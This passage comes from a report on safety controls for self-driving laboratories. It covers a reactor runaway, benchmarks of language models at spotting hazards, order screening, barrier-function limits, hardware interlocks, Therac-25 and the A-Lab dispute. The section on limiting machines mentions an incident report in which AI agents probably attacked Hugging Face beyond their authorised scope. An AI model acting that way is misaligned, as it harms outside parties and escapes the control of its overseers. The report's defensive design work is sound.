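Three of T2's first ten full-scale batches heated up unexpectedly, and one of them became a runaway reaction. T2 changed the recipe each time without repeating a batch to isolate the cause, and declared the start-up a success after Batch 11. At Batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third, and the Board found no record of any new analysis. A self-driving laboratory could make much the same mistake, because it is designed to change its recipe every round and could treat an unexpected temperature as one more result to learn from. An unexplained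 temperature rise should stop the campaign until somebody has found the cause.

On the day of the explosion, the cooling almost certainly failed. The system used city water and had no immediate backup. The operator had someone call the owners about a cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst. Its rupture disk was designed to break and release excess pressure at 400 pounds per square inch. The Board calculated that a disk set to 75 would probably have vented the reactor during the first reaction. Once the second reaction had begun, a disk of any size set to 400 was unlikely to prevent the explosion.

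A design consultant had told T2 that it needed a hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a process step by step and consider what each possible deviation, such as lost cooling or a wrong quantity, would cause. The Board found no evidence that T2 did one. Software could do part of this work for every procedure by repeating the temperature calculation for a list of faults. For example, if a robot mistakenly doubled the reagent concentration in the dye step, the maximum temperature would rise from 96 to about 151 °C.

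T2 had developed its process mainly from patents, which generally describe the chemistry but not the hazards. The Board searched the literature and found nothing about the reactivity hazards of making this additive. A language model searching the same literature would probably have reported, accurately but unhelpfully, that there were no known hazards.

Regulation had a similar gap. The main US process safety rules apply to listed chemicals and to large quantities of flammable material, and they did not cover the process. More than half of the 167 serious reactive accidents in an earlier U.S. Chemical Safety Board study involved chemicals outside those rules.

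Food ingredients can undergo runaway reactions, a hazard that a check for dangerous-sounding chemicals alone would miss. In November 2024, a 2,500-gallon reactor making caramel colouring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two workers. In its final report, released in May, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) attributes the explosion to a runaway decomposition involving the sugar ingredient. The earlier *Givaudan Second Investigation Update* (2025) describes tests in which both the mixture and the sugar ingredient alone could undergo a runaway reaction within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure.

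### Whether AI models notice hazards

Someone has to notice a hazard before anyone can calculate it. Language models are obvious candidates for this job because they were trained on a great deal of text about chemical safety. They do well on exam questions but much worse when they have to find the hazards in a situation themselves.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests both abilities with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. Its later version covers 19 models, including some from early 2025. GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text questions correctly. The best score any model achieved at identifying the hazards in the scenarios was 67.85%.

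That best score came from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model, largely because it listed more hazards. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number, GPT-4o and o3-mini beat it. An operator choosing a checker should therefore count its false alarms as well as the hazards it finds.

The models averaged 70% on the most common hazards, such as flammable solvents, but 53% on anticipating improper operation, which is closer to what went wrong at T2. Giving them safety documents to search lowered the scores of most models, including the strongest, perhaps because general advice distracted them from the details of the scenario.

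Robots also have to recognise hazards through cameras. Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, built 164 tasks from a robot's views of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Some tasks were harmless, while in others the robot should have stopped and called for help or refused outright. These are some of the results:

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
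| Safety score on open questions | 87.3% | 53.7% | 52.6% |
| Underestimated the danger in higher-risk tasks | 5.5% | 32.9% | 22.9% |

The last row matters most for an unreviewed pipeline, because a model that underestimates the danger will proceed. Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones probably do better. The gap between the multiple-choice and open questions is also a reason to be cautious about safety claims based on exam scores.

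Models can also invent hazards. *PolyReal* (2026), a benchmark on polymer science, describes a photograph of a laboratory bench with a large container of flammable solvent left on it. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the fire risk but cited a heater that was not in the picture as the source of ignition. *PolyReal* attributes this error to safety documents often mentioning reactors and heaters together. An automatic pipeline might stop a safe run because of an invented heater that a person could dismiss in seconds.

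A model checking a synthesis may also look up the wrong substance. In *ChEmREF* (2025), a test of models as advisers in chemical emergencies, the best model got 68.0% of conversions between chemical names and other notations exactly right. A checker that converts a structure to the wrong name will retrieve the safety data for a different chemical. This conversion follows fixed rules, so ordinary chemistry software should do it.

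*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tested frontier models on laboratory chemistry skills in August. They answered basic questions about small molecules reasonably well, but even the strongest models did only modestly better than chance at predicting the outcome of a reaction. A checker that can't predict what will form can't reliably predict a dangerous by-product. The models had no laboratory and no chance to refine their answers, so an agent with both might do better.

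### Rules that ordinary software can enforce

Fixed rules can also catch chemical hazards, but only if they describe the chemistry in enough detail. In the system that Delley and colleagues designed, a simulator checks each plan against tables of incompatible chemicals and rejects combinations that could react dangerously. Such a table would catch an acid added to the wrong waste bottle. It would have worked less well at T2, where every batch put sodium and the solvent in the same reactor, and the two reacted violently only above 199 °C. A table with a simple yes or no for each pair would have either banned the process or approved it at any temperature, so the rule needs to include a temperature limit.

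Software can also control laboratory equipment well without checking for chemical hazards. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a study from the University of Toronto, an AI agent chose which samples an instrument should analyse. Software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main run, for instance because a sample was already in the queue, but none of its rules covered whether an experiment was hazardous. The Toronto researchers propose adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that Kang, Leong and colleagues presented in June 2026, to assess hazards before a person approves the limits of a campaign. This seems a sensible place for it, but they did not test the combination.

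For now, a language model is most useful for suggesting hazards that the fixed rules have missed, and as with machine instructions, it should never overrule those rules. A pipeline could run a procedure without individual review if:

- every figure in the temperature and pressure calculations comes from a measurement or a deliberately pessimistic estimate;
- the maximum temperature stays well below the 24-hour limit, even with the listed faults;
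- the batch is small enough for the enclosure to contain the result if the calculation is wrong.

The size limit is the most valuable of these protections because it limits the harm even when a reaction behaves unexpectedly. Five millilitres of the dye mixture can release 1 kilojoule, about enough to warm a cup of water by one degree. The same mixture in a reactor the size of T2's would release nearly 2 million kilojoules. Interlocks (covered in a later section) can enforce the limits on volume and temperature. A larger batch should require new measurements, even if many small batches have succeeded.

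### Screening customers, orders and designs

None of these calculations would stop a pipeline from using a safe process to make a poison. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI for molecular design, points out that the abilities that help discover drugs can also produce highly toxic compounds. Suppliers look for such misuse in three places.

Customer screening checks who is ordering, whether their organisation exists and whether the order fits its work. Order screening covers the materials, quantity and destination. Design screening compares a molecular structure, DNA sequence or part with records of known dangerous ones. A match should normally lead to questions before a refusal, since a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to place an order that would be alarming from an unknown buyer.

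Early chemistry agents relied heavily on filtering requests. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes a tool in ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, that reviewed what the user asked for. Such filtering is worth doing, but the design software may produce something the user did not describe. A language model's own refusals are not dependable either. In *onepot-Bench 0*, the models' safety behaviour did not consistently match the chemical risk, so a pipeline that relied on it could reject a harmless dye and allow something more dangerous.

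The main screening should therefore examine the final design and quantity just before production, using software that the design agent can't alter. The result should go in the signed package that the equipment checks before a run. If a design fails, the pipeline should stop the campaign and alert a person. Most other checks return their errors to the design agent so that it can try again, but doing that here could let the agent keep revising a prohibited product until it passes.

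### Designs that are on no list

A hazard list can contain only what somebody has already identified as dangerous, but design software is meant to propose things nobody has made before. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that the screening software used for DNA orders had failed to flag some AI-designed variants of known hazardous proteins. After its developers updated it, the software caught most of these variants.

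The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists certain chemicals for declaration and inspection, but it bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. This is a good legal rule, but software can't apply it by itself. A program can compare two chemical structures, but it can't tell from a toxic molecule's structure whether the buyer wants to study it or hurt someone with it.

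Screening can look for designs that resemble known hazards, or use a surrogate model to predict harmful effects. Both methods can find hazards that a list of prohibited products misses. They also flag many legitimate orders, because many medicines and pesticides are toxic. The model's predictions are least reliable for the most unusual molecules.

Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers then have to clear about 1,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one, assuming the software flags it. To distinguish it from the others, they will need information about the customers and enough time to read it. Loosening the threshold would reduce this work but also let more dangerous designs through, so the supplier should budget for the reviews.

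### Who sees the whole order

A pipeline often buys materials from one company, sends part of the work to another and finishes the product itself. Each supplier can check its own part but may not know what that part is for. The controlling software usually has the complete design, so it is the best place for a full check. But the software belongs to the customer, the party the suppliers are trying to assess, so they can't rely on that check alone.

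One remedy is for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way for DNA suppliers to do this. Another is to attach a verified record of the customer and the intended use to every order, including orders that a contractor passes on. Both raise privacy and commercial secrecy problems, because a drug company will not want its suppliers to learn what it is developing. A trusted body that can compare orders without showing them to competitors would reduce these problems, but someone would have to pay for it and decide who may use the results.

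### How the rules compare

The four areas most relevant to automated production have very different rules:

| Area | Who has to check | How far the duty is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | mainly companies that sell DNA or synthesis machines | varies by country; often guidance or a condition of public funding |
| Chemicals | governments, manufacturers, sellers and exporters | compulsory for listed chemicals and for weapons of any kind |
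| Remote laboratories | mostly the laboratory itself | few duties specific to remote work |
| 3D-printed weapons | mostly the person who makes or owns one | compulsory, but rules on digital files and printers vary widely |

Screening is most developed for DNA synthesis. In April 2024, the United States published a framework directing federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but the government missed that deadline. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement.

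Chemical law is older and stricter than the law on DNA synthesis, but it relies heavily on lists of substances. The European Union, for example, restricts public sales of certain ingredients for explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Companies that make molecules to order must obey the laws on listed substances, but unlike many DNA suppliers, they have no common international system for screening new structures.

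A remote laboratory is subject to the laws on whatever it handles, but otherwise it largely decides for itself how to vet the people who send it instructions. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* proposes security tiers that could become a common standard, but laboratories are not obliged to follow them. This gap matters because the laboratory may be the only organisation that sees both the instructions and the finished product.

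Weapons law mainly covers the finished object. British law forbids anyone to make a firearm without authority, whatever the method. US federal law bans guns that metal detectors can't find, and some states have stricter rules on homemade weapons. In 2015, however, New South Wales made it an offence to possess digital plans for a firearm without authority. In early 2026, legislators in New York and Washington State proposed that 3D printers recognise and block files for gun parts. As with screening molecules, this would be difficult because many parts have innocent uses and a new shape may match nothing on record.

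Several of these rules were under revision in 2025 and 2026, so an operator should confirm the current text before relying on them. Even where the law requires little, the operator of an unreviewed pipeline should screen every customer and final design, because there may be no later check.

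## Limiting what the machines can do during a run

The checks on designs, instructions and chemistry finish before the equipment starts. Once it is running, the cooling water may fail, somebody may leave a clamp in the way, or the plan may turn out to have been wrong from the start. The agent that wrote the plan is badly placed to notice, because it will probably judge the run by the same assumptions. Agents also sometimes act beyond their authorised scope. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that the company's agents had probably carried out an attack in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A pipeline therefore needs limits that apply throughout the run and that the designing agent cannot change or switch off.

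### Writing limits that software can check

The paper *Safe-SDL* (February 2026) proposes a way to set and enforce such limits in self-driving laboratories. It writes each limit as a formula whose result is zero or negative while the laboratory is within the limit. For a heater that must not exceed 80 °C, the formula is the temperature minus 80. It gives −5 at 75 °C and +3 at 83 °C, so software can tell immediately whether the heater is within its limit. The laboratory may run only while every formula's result is zero or negative.

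The paper's examples include keeping a vessel below 80% of its rated burst pressure, solvent vapour below the permitted exposure level, and oxygen below 50 parts per million in an inert atmosphere. For the milling machine that makes the pump bracket, the list might contain a maximum spindle speed and the zones around the clamps that the tool must not enter.

A limit works only if the equipment can measure what it restricts. A heater can be held below a set temperature because it has a thermometer, but a rule that two chemicals must never be mixed relies on a record of what each bottle contains, so it fails if a bottle is mislabeled.

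Most laboratories already have safety rules, but they are sentences written for people. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a language model to convert such sentences into automatic checks. A warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient in bleach), for example, becomes three things:

- the actions to watch, which are pouring, transferring and mixing;
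- a condition, which is that the receiving container must not already hold the other chemical;
- a response, which is to block the action.

In simulation, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when the untrained model translated the rules into checks and 23.8% when the best trained version did. Both figures are for robots with checks, so they don't show how much safer the checks make a robot. On rules from unfamiliar sources, the best version reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time, although some of its other answers may have been close enough to work. One list of limits can serve a whole class of products, so a person has time to write the list, or at least to read every line.

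Some limits concern the order of actions. *LabEvolver* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, checks each action just before the robot performs it and blocks an arm from picking up a pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. Limits can also cover the agent's requests, as in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, where software stopped the Toronto agent from repeatedly submitting the same request.

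### Correcting a command before it reaches the equipment

A limit of 80 °C is not enough by itself, because a heater running at full power at 79.9 °C is within the limit and about to break it. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a controller that restricts how fast the temperature may rise as it gets closer to the limit. The method, known as a control barrier function, comes from earlier work in control theory. For the heater, the rule is:

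permitted rise per minute = constant × (80 − current temperature)

With a constant of 0.1 per minute, the rule lets the temperature rise by up to 1 °C per minute at 70 °C, but by only 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C. If the temperature always rises as fast as the rule permits, a mixture at 70 °C will reach 76.3 °C after ten minutes and 79.5 °C after thirty. It approaches 80 °C but never passes it.

To apply the rule, the controller has to account for all the heat entering the mixture. Suppose the flask holds a litre of the dye mixture, which takes 1.8 kilojoules to warm by one degree, and the reaction gives off 20 watts. If no heat escapes except through the cooling system, the controller permits the following:

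| Temperature | Permitted rise per minute | Permitted total heat | What the equipment may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 2 °C | 60 W | heat with up to 40 W |
| 70 °C | 1 °C | 30 W | heat with up to 10 W |
| 78 °C | 0.2 °C | 6 W | must remove at least 14 W |
| 80 °C | 0 °C | 0 W | must remove at least 20 W |

The controller makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. If the agent commands 25 watts of heating at 70 °C, the controller reduces the power to 10 watts. If the agent commands 5 watts, the controller leaves the command unchanged. The agent can therefore experiment freely as long as it stays well within the limits.

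However, a corrected command produces a different experiment from the one the agent planned. The pipeline should record the correction, or the agent may learn from a result that it attributes to the wrong temperature. Keeping the flask cooler than planned can also let unreacted reagent build up, so the limits on heating and the reagent pump have to work together.

### When the guarantee fails

The mathematics guarantees safety only if, at every temperature within the limit, the equipment has some command available that satisfies the rule. Suppose the reaction is giving off 60 watts at 78 °C and the cooling system can remove at most 50. Even with the heater off and the cooling at full power, the remaining 10 watts raise the temperature by 0.33 °C per minute, which is more than the 0.2 °C per minute the rule permits. The mixture reacts faster as it warms, so the controller can't stop it from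 passing 80 °C.

This is the start of a thermal runaway, and better control software will not prevent it. The operator has to use a smaller batch, a slower addition or stronger cooling.

Delays can break the guarantee too. With a constant of 2 per minute instead of 0.1, the rule would permit a rise of 4 °C per minute at 78 °C. If the controller reads the thermometer every 30 seconds, the mixture could reach 80 °C by the next reading. A hotplate also stores heat, so it may keep warming the flask after the controller switches it off. If the thermometer has slipped out of the liquid, the controller will calculate a command that is safe for the measured temperature but may not be safe for the mixture.

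Some processes are too fast for this kind of control. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which uses a burst of electricity to heat a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. In such cases, it recommends limiting the available energy so that the equipment can't release enough to cause serious harm even if the controls fail.

### Reserving, simulating and confirming an action

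*Safe-SDL* also proposes a fixed sequence for each physical action, modelled on database transactions. To pump 20 millilitres of reagent into a flask, for example, the software first records the agent's request, reserves the pump and the flask, and reads the sensors. It then simulates the addition and checks the predicted temperatures and volumes against the limits. If they pass, the software starts the pump, compares the sensor readings with the prediction while the pump runs, and stops it if they differ too much. Finally, it confirms the result, perhaps by weighing the flask, and releases the equipment.

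Reserving the equipment prevents a fault that separate checks would miss. For example, two agents might each request to add 20 millilitres to a 50-millilitre flask that already contains 20. Each request on its own would bring the total to 40 and pass the volume check, but the two together would bring it to 60 and overflow the flask.

The comparison with databases is less helpful when something goes wrong. A bank can reverse a failed transfer, but if the pump stops after 12 millilitres, nobody can take the reagent back out of the mixture. *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" after a failure without explaining how this would work for chemicals. The pipeline should treat the flask's contents as unknown until a person or an instrument has measured them.

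The paper is also inconsistent about automatic retries. To prevent them, its appendix requires an acknowledgement and an analysis of the cause after a failed action, but in its main example the system rejects a command and immediately prompts the AI to write another. Automatic retries seem reasonable when a simulation rejects a plan before it runs on the equipment. After a failure in the physical equipment, a person should find the cause before the system tries again.

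### What Safe-SDL demonstrated

That example is also the paper's main evidence that the system works. An AI planner asks to add a catalyst all at once, the simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, and the system rejects the command. The planner then spreads the addition over 30 minutes, and the reaction runs safely. *Safe-SDL* calls this a "documented intervention" in a passage about UniLabOS, a laboratory control system.

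But *UniLabOS* (2025), the paper it cites for that system, reports no such event. The chemistry robot in that paper made 5.3 grams of an ester in two steps. Both papers use the abbreviation CRUTD for their transactions, but with different meanings. In *UniLabOS* it stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, operations that keep the digital inventory consistent with the physical materials. Keeping the inventory accurate is useful, but it doesn't show that the system can prevent a runaway reaction.

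*Safe-SDL* also cites language models' poor results on laboratory safety tests, which are a good reason to want outside limits but don't show that these particular limits work. The paper reports no measured reduction in accidents or unsafe commands, and its release note leaves deployment results to later versions. It is best read as a design proposal based on established control theory. Delley and colleagues have built the paper's idea of operating limits into the simulator that checks their robot's commands.

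### Safety systems that share as little as possible

Long before language models existed, engineers dealt with unreliable control systems in chemical plants and robot cells, mainly by keeping the safety system separate from the ordinary controls.

IEC 61511, an international standard for process plants, covers safety functions that consist of a sensor, a logic unit and a device that acts on the process, such as a valve. A dye reactor might have a second thermometer wired to its own relay. At 85 °C, the relay cuts power to the heater and closes the reagent valve, whatever the main software commands. The standard grades these functions into four levels by how often they may fail when needed. The lowest level requires fewer than one failure in ten, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

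The two-part standard ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and the cells they work in. A typical cell has a fence and a gate switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. A safety-rated part of the robot's controller can also enforce limits on speed and position. The agent may write any program for the robot, but the program must have no way to disable the gate switch.

Two protective layers are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose each fails once in every 100 demands. The probability that both fail is then:

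0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a deposit that coats both thermometers. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each layer's separate failures have a probability of 0.009. The combined figure is:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 in 925

The shared cause makes a double failure about 11 times as likely. If the reactor needs its protection 50 times a year, both layers will fail together about once in 200 years without the shared cause, but about once in 18 or 19 years with it. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the probability of all three failing would still be about 0.001. Using a different kind of sensor in a different place would reduce the risk more.

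*Safe-SDL* argues that a single fault would have to get through several independent layers to cause harm. Its barrier controller would run on dedicated hardware, which protects it from faults in the planning software. But the simulation, the limit check and the barrier controller could all use the same thermometer, and a falsely low reading would then cause errors in all three. The paper does recommend combining different kinds of sensor, and fitting pressure vessels with relief valves or rupture disks. The valves and disks work without software, but they must be the right size and open at the right pressure, as the explosion at T2 Laboratories showed.

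### What happened when Therac-25 lost its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved equipment into the beam to spread the electrons or convert them into X-rays. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a patient could receive a concentrated beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries.

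The manufacturer, AECL, removed many of the earlier models' hardware interlocks from the Therac-25 and relied almost entirely on software for safety, as Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains. The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that led to deaths in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Its safety record was therefore poor evidence about its software. A pipeline should log every interlock activation and have somebody investigate, because an interlock that keeps preventing accidents may be hiding a fault elsewhere.

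The Therac-25's dose sensors also failed, because the intense beam overloaded them and they indicated a low dose when the patient had received a huge one. An interlock's sensor has to work under accident conditions as well as in normal operation. For the dye reactor, a thermometer that reads only up to 100 °C would be a poor choice if a runaway reaction could reach 200 °C.

AECL's first safety analysis left out the software. After one accident, the company blamed a faulty microswitch, replaced the design and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude, a figure that Leveson and Turner find hard to justify. In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also planned to add a circuit that would shut off the beam after one pulse if the radiation was too high.

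Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Engineers can keep the interlocks and still get this wrong, because software often controls the hardware backups that remain, as Leveson observed three decades later in *The Therac-25*. An operator should trace the wire from each gate switch and thermometer. If a wire leads to a computer that the agent can reprogram, that interlock is not independent.

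### Whether an AI model can act as an interlock

Fixed sensors can't detect every danger, such as a person lying on the floor in a robot's path. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the University of Liverpool that uses vision-language models to recognise such dangers. It checks camera images for people who have collapsed or are not wearing lab coats, and infrared images for fires. It can freeze mobile robots, move them elsewhere and alert staff.

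The paper reports success rates of 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding what to do. It doesn't explain how the 88% was calculated, but it is close to the average of the best overall scores in the paper's harder image test, which were about 90% for recognising people on the floor and 86% for recognising whether people wore lab coats. The images in that test showed up to three people, some partly hidden. The preprint by Munguia-Galeano and colleagues (2025) reported 97% instead of 88%, which is similar to the published scores on simpler images of one person. None of these scores covers fires, which the system detects with a temperature threshold instead of a language model.

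The 95% figure is how often a model chose suitable places for three robots after an accident or fire. It comes from sets of ten trials, with scores such as 10 out of 10 using one kind of map and 9 out of 10 using another. In these trials, an ordinary program had already removed the dangerous locations from the list of choices. When the models had to choose without a list, they succeeded in only 2 to 6 trials out of 10. The researchers used recorded video and simulated emergencies.

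Neither figure would justify using the system as an interlock. A failure rate of 12% does not meet even the lowest level in IEC 61511. A rate of 5% would appear to meet it, but 19 successes in 20 trials are also consistent with a true success rate of about 75%. False alarms are also a problem. The best model for detecting collapsed people wrongly flagged 17% of the images in which nobody had collapsed. At one image a minute, that would be about 80 false alarms in an eight-hour day, and staff would soon disconnect the system.

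It is also too slow for many accidents. The models usually took 3 to 10 seconds to answer on the simpler images and 6 to 18 on the harder ones. A robot arm moving at one metre per second could travel three metres before the fastest of these answers arrived. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues rightly say that the system is not ready for full-scale safety use and should add to existing alarms, not replace them. The models they tested were small or old. Current ones would probably score higher on images, but they would still depend on a camera, computer and network.

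### Stopping without making things worse

An interlock has to put the equipment into a safe state, and switching everything off may not do that:

| Equipment | What could happen if all power went off | A safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor with a hot mixture | stirring and cooling stop while the reaction continues | close the reagent valve, turn off the heater, and keep stirring and cooling on backup power |
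| Arm carrying a flask | the gripper opens and drops the flask | slow down under control, keep the grip closed, then apply the brakes and cut power to the motors |
| Mill cutting a bracket | the cutter jams in the metal | stop moving forward, withdraw the cutter, then stop the spindle |
| Metal printer | the protective gas stops while the metal and powder are still hot | turn off the laser and keep the gas flowing until they cool |

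The right choice also depends on whether anyone is nearby. If an arm is about to hit someone, dropping the flask may be the lesser harm. Machine-safety standards therefore allow some stops that cut power immediately and others that slow the machine first. The hazard analysis should specify which stop each sensor triggers, because there will be no time to decide during an accident.

Sometimes the best response is to keep running more gently. In a test described in *UniLabOS*, a sensor on an electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, detected a surge in dissolved solids that could have damaged the catalyst. The software increased the flow of water and switched to an operating mode that cut the current from 1.5 to about 0.69 amps. When the water quality recovered, the electrolyser returned to normal production. This protected equipment rather than people, but a reactor could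 use a similar fallback if its cooling weakened.

A stop that is safe for people can still ruin the product. If a metal printer pauses halfway through a bracket, the top layer cools, and the next one may not bond to it properly. The finished bracket could look normal but have a weak plane through the middle. The pipeline should scrap any part whose production stopped unexpectedly, unless tests have shown that a pause of that length does no harm.

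The plan should also cover losing the network. UniLabOS lets local equipment continue with queued tasks when its connection to the cloud fails. This is better than abandoning a hot reactor, but a remote operator's command to stop might never arrive, so the emergency stop and the interlocks must work locally. Before the first real campaign, the operator should fill the reactor with water, disconnect the network and then the main power, and check that the valves, stirrer and cooling do what the plan says.

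## Testing what was made before it is released or learned from

An operator tests a finished product to decide whether it can go to the customer. In a self-driving loop, the design software also learns from the result, so a wrong reading can distort later designs as well.

Suppose the dye must absorb light at 500 nanometres, and the spectrophotometer reads 8 nanometres too high. The pipeline rejects a dye that absorbs at 500, because it reads as 508, and releases one that absorbs at 492, because it reads as 500. It also adds every wrong value to the surrogate model's training data. After somebody repairs the instrument, the model will keep proposing dyes that absorb at 492 until enough new measurements outweigh the old ones.

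Random scatter harms a search less than a constant error like this one, because scatter tends to average out over many experiments. The optimiser's curse still applies, meaning that the winner's result was probably helped by luck, so the operator should measure the winner again before releasing it. This second check is useful because a repeated measurement, unlike a repeated simulation, has a new random error.

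### What the A-Lab claimed

The best-known dispute over automatic test results concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (November 2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. The 58 targets came from databases of calculated materials, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported making 52 of them.

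The evidence for each success was X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so each compound produces its own pattern of peaks. A robot ground the product into powder, and an instrument scanned it for eight minutes. The software then had to work out which compounds could have produced the pattern:

1. A neural network compared the pattern with those of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. It ran 100 times with a random half of its connections switched off, and the compound it chose most often became the answer.
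2. A second program performed Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This also gave each compound's share of the powder by weight.
3. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counted a success. Otherwise, it tried another recipe if it had one left.

The software had no measured patterns for the targets, so it used patterns calculated from their predicted structures.

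The A-Lab also kept a list of which pairs of ingredients had reacted and what they had formed, which grew to 88 reactions. If a new recipe produced the same intermediate compounds as an earlier one, the software could infer the rest and skip the remaining experiments. This reduced the number of possible experiments by up to 80% for some targets. However, a misidentified intermediate could make the software abandon a good recipe, and no later measurement would reveal the mistake because the experiment would never be run.

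### The reanalysis

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (March 2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalyzed 43 products, the original 41 and two that had needed human help. They concluded that none was new and that the software had misidentified the large majority.

Their main objection concerns disorder. The atoms in a crystal occupy repeating positions, and the databases assign each position to one element because the calculations can't put half an iron atom and half a chromium atom in the same place. In a real furnace, two similar metals often share these positions at random. A database can therefore list an ordered compound as unknown when chemists have already made the disordered version. Leeman and colleagues think this happened with two thirds of the claimed successes.

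Diffraction can often distinguish the two versions, because ordering may add peaks or change their heights. But if the two metals have almost the same number of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the patterns may look the same.

Leeman and colleagues also found models that fit the measurements very poorly, and patterns that a mixture of known compounds explained better. A few identifications were correct, but the compounds were already known. Other researchers had reported three of these compounds after the database's information was collected but before the A-Lab paper appeared.

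They also criticise looking only for evidence that the target is present. A laboratory should try to explain the pattern without the target, using leftover ingredients, contaminants and known compounds that might form. If these fit equally well, the pattern is not evidence of a new material. Software can apply this rule to every sample, and the rule is probably the dispute's most useful lesson for somebody building a pipeline.

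### The reply and the correction

A Chemistry World opinion column quotes an early response from the A-Lab's side, in which one of the researchers accepted that people would have identified the products better. The response also included the line "a human in the loop is still required".

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) formally corrected the paper more than two years after it was published. *Author Correction* explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. Szymanski and colleagues removed one compound because the training data had mistakenly included it. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive.

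The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gives a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%. It also acknowledges earlier experimental reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

The correction doesn't go as far as saying that none of the compounds was truly novel, although *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) presents this as established. The correction also stands by 36 identifications that Leeman and colleagues mostly dispute.

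Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while the critics count it as a different compound that was already known. Both descriptions could be accurate for the same powder. On the rest, the findings conflict. Szymanski and colleagues report that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included, but the critics found that known compounds explained some patterns better. The manual check is good evidence that most of the software's results weren't spurious, but the same group did it using the same diffraction data. Resolving the remaining cases would take a different kind of measurement.

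### Not made, not identified, or not new

These problems are easy to confuse, and a pipeline needs a different response to each.

The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 57 targets. In 11 cases the reactions were too slow. Two of those compounds formed when people reground the powder and heated it to a higher temperature, so a better recipe may be enough in such cases. In three other cases, the database was probably wrong about the target's stability. For example, every attempt to make one lanthanum manganese oxide produced another, LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that the calculations had rated as highly unstable. Trying more recipes here would waste time, and the result is more useful as a correction to the database.

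The A-Lab may have made the four inconclusive compounds, but diffraction alone can't establish that it did. The software recorded all four as successes because its only other option was failure. Either label can mislead later cycles, so the pipeline should have a third label, "inconclusive", and should not release such a product or learn from it until another method has shown whether it is the intended compound.

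Checking whether a compound is new takes a literature search as well as a measurement, because the answer depends on what other people have made. Novelty matters much more to a laboratory paid to discover materials than to a company selling wall brackets. The problem is not limited to the A-Lab. In the November 2025 talk *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) discussed known disordered materials that researchers misclassify as new. One example was a tantalum chromium oxide predicted by Microsoft's MatterGen, which turned out to be disordered when chemists made it.

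A correctly identified product may still be too impure to release. Many of the A-Lab's 36 confirmed powders contained prominent by-products. Requiring more than half of the powder to be the target is sensible for choosing the next recipe, but that threshold would be too low for releasing a dye that has to be 98% pure. A pipeline should therefore set separate thresholds for learning and release.

### What inspection can find in a fabricated part

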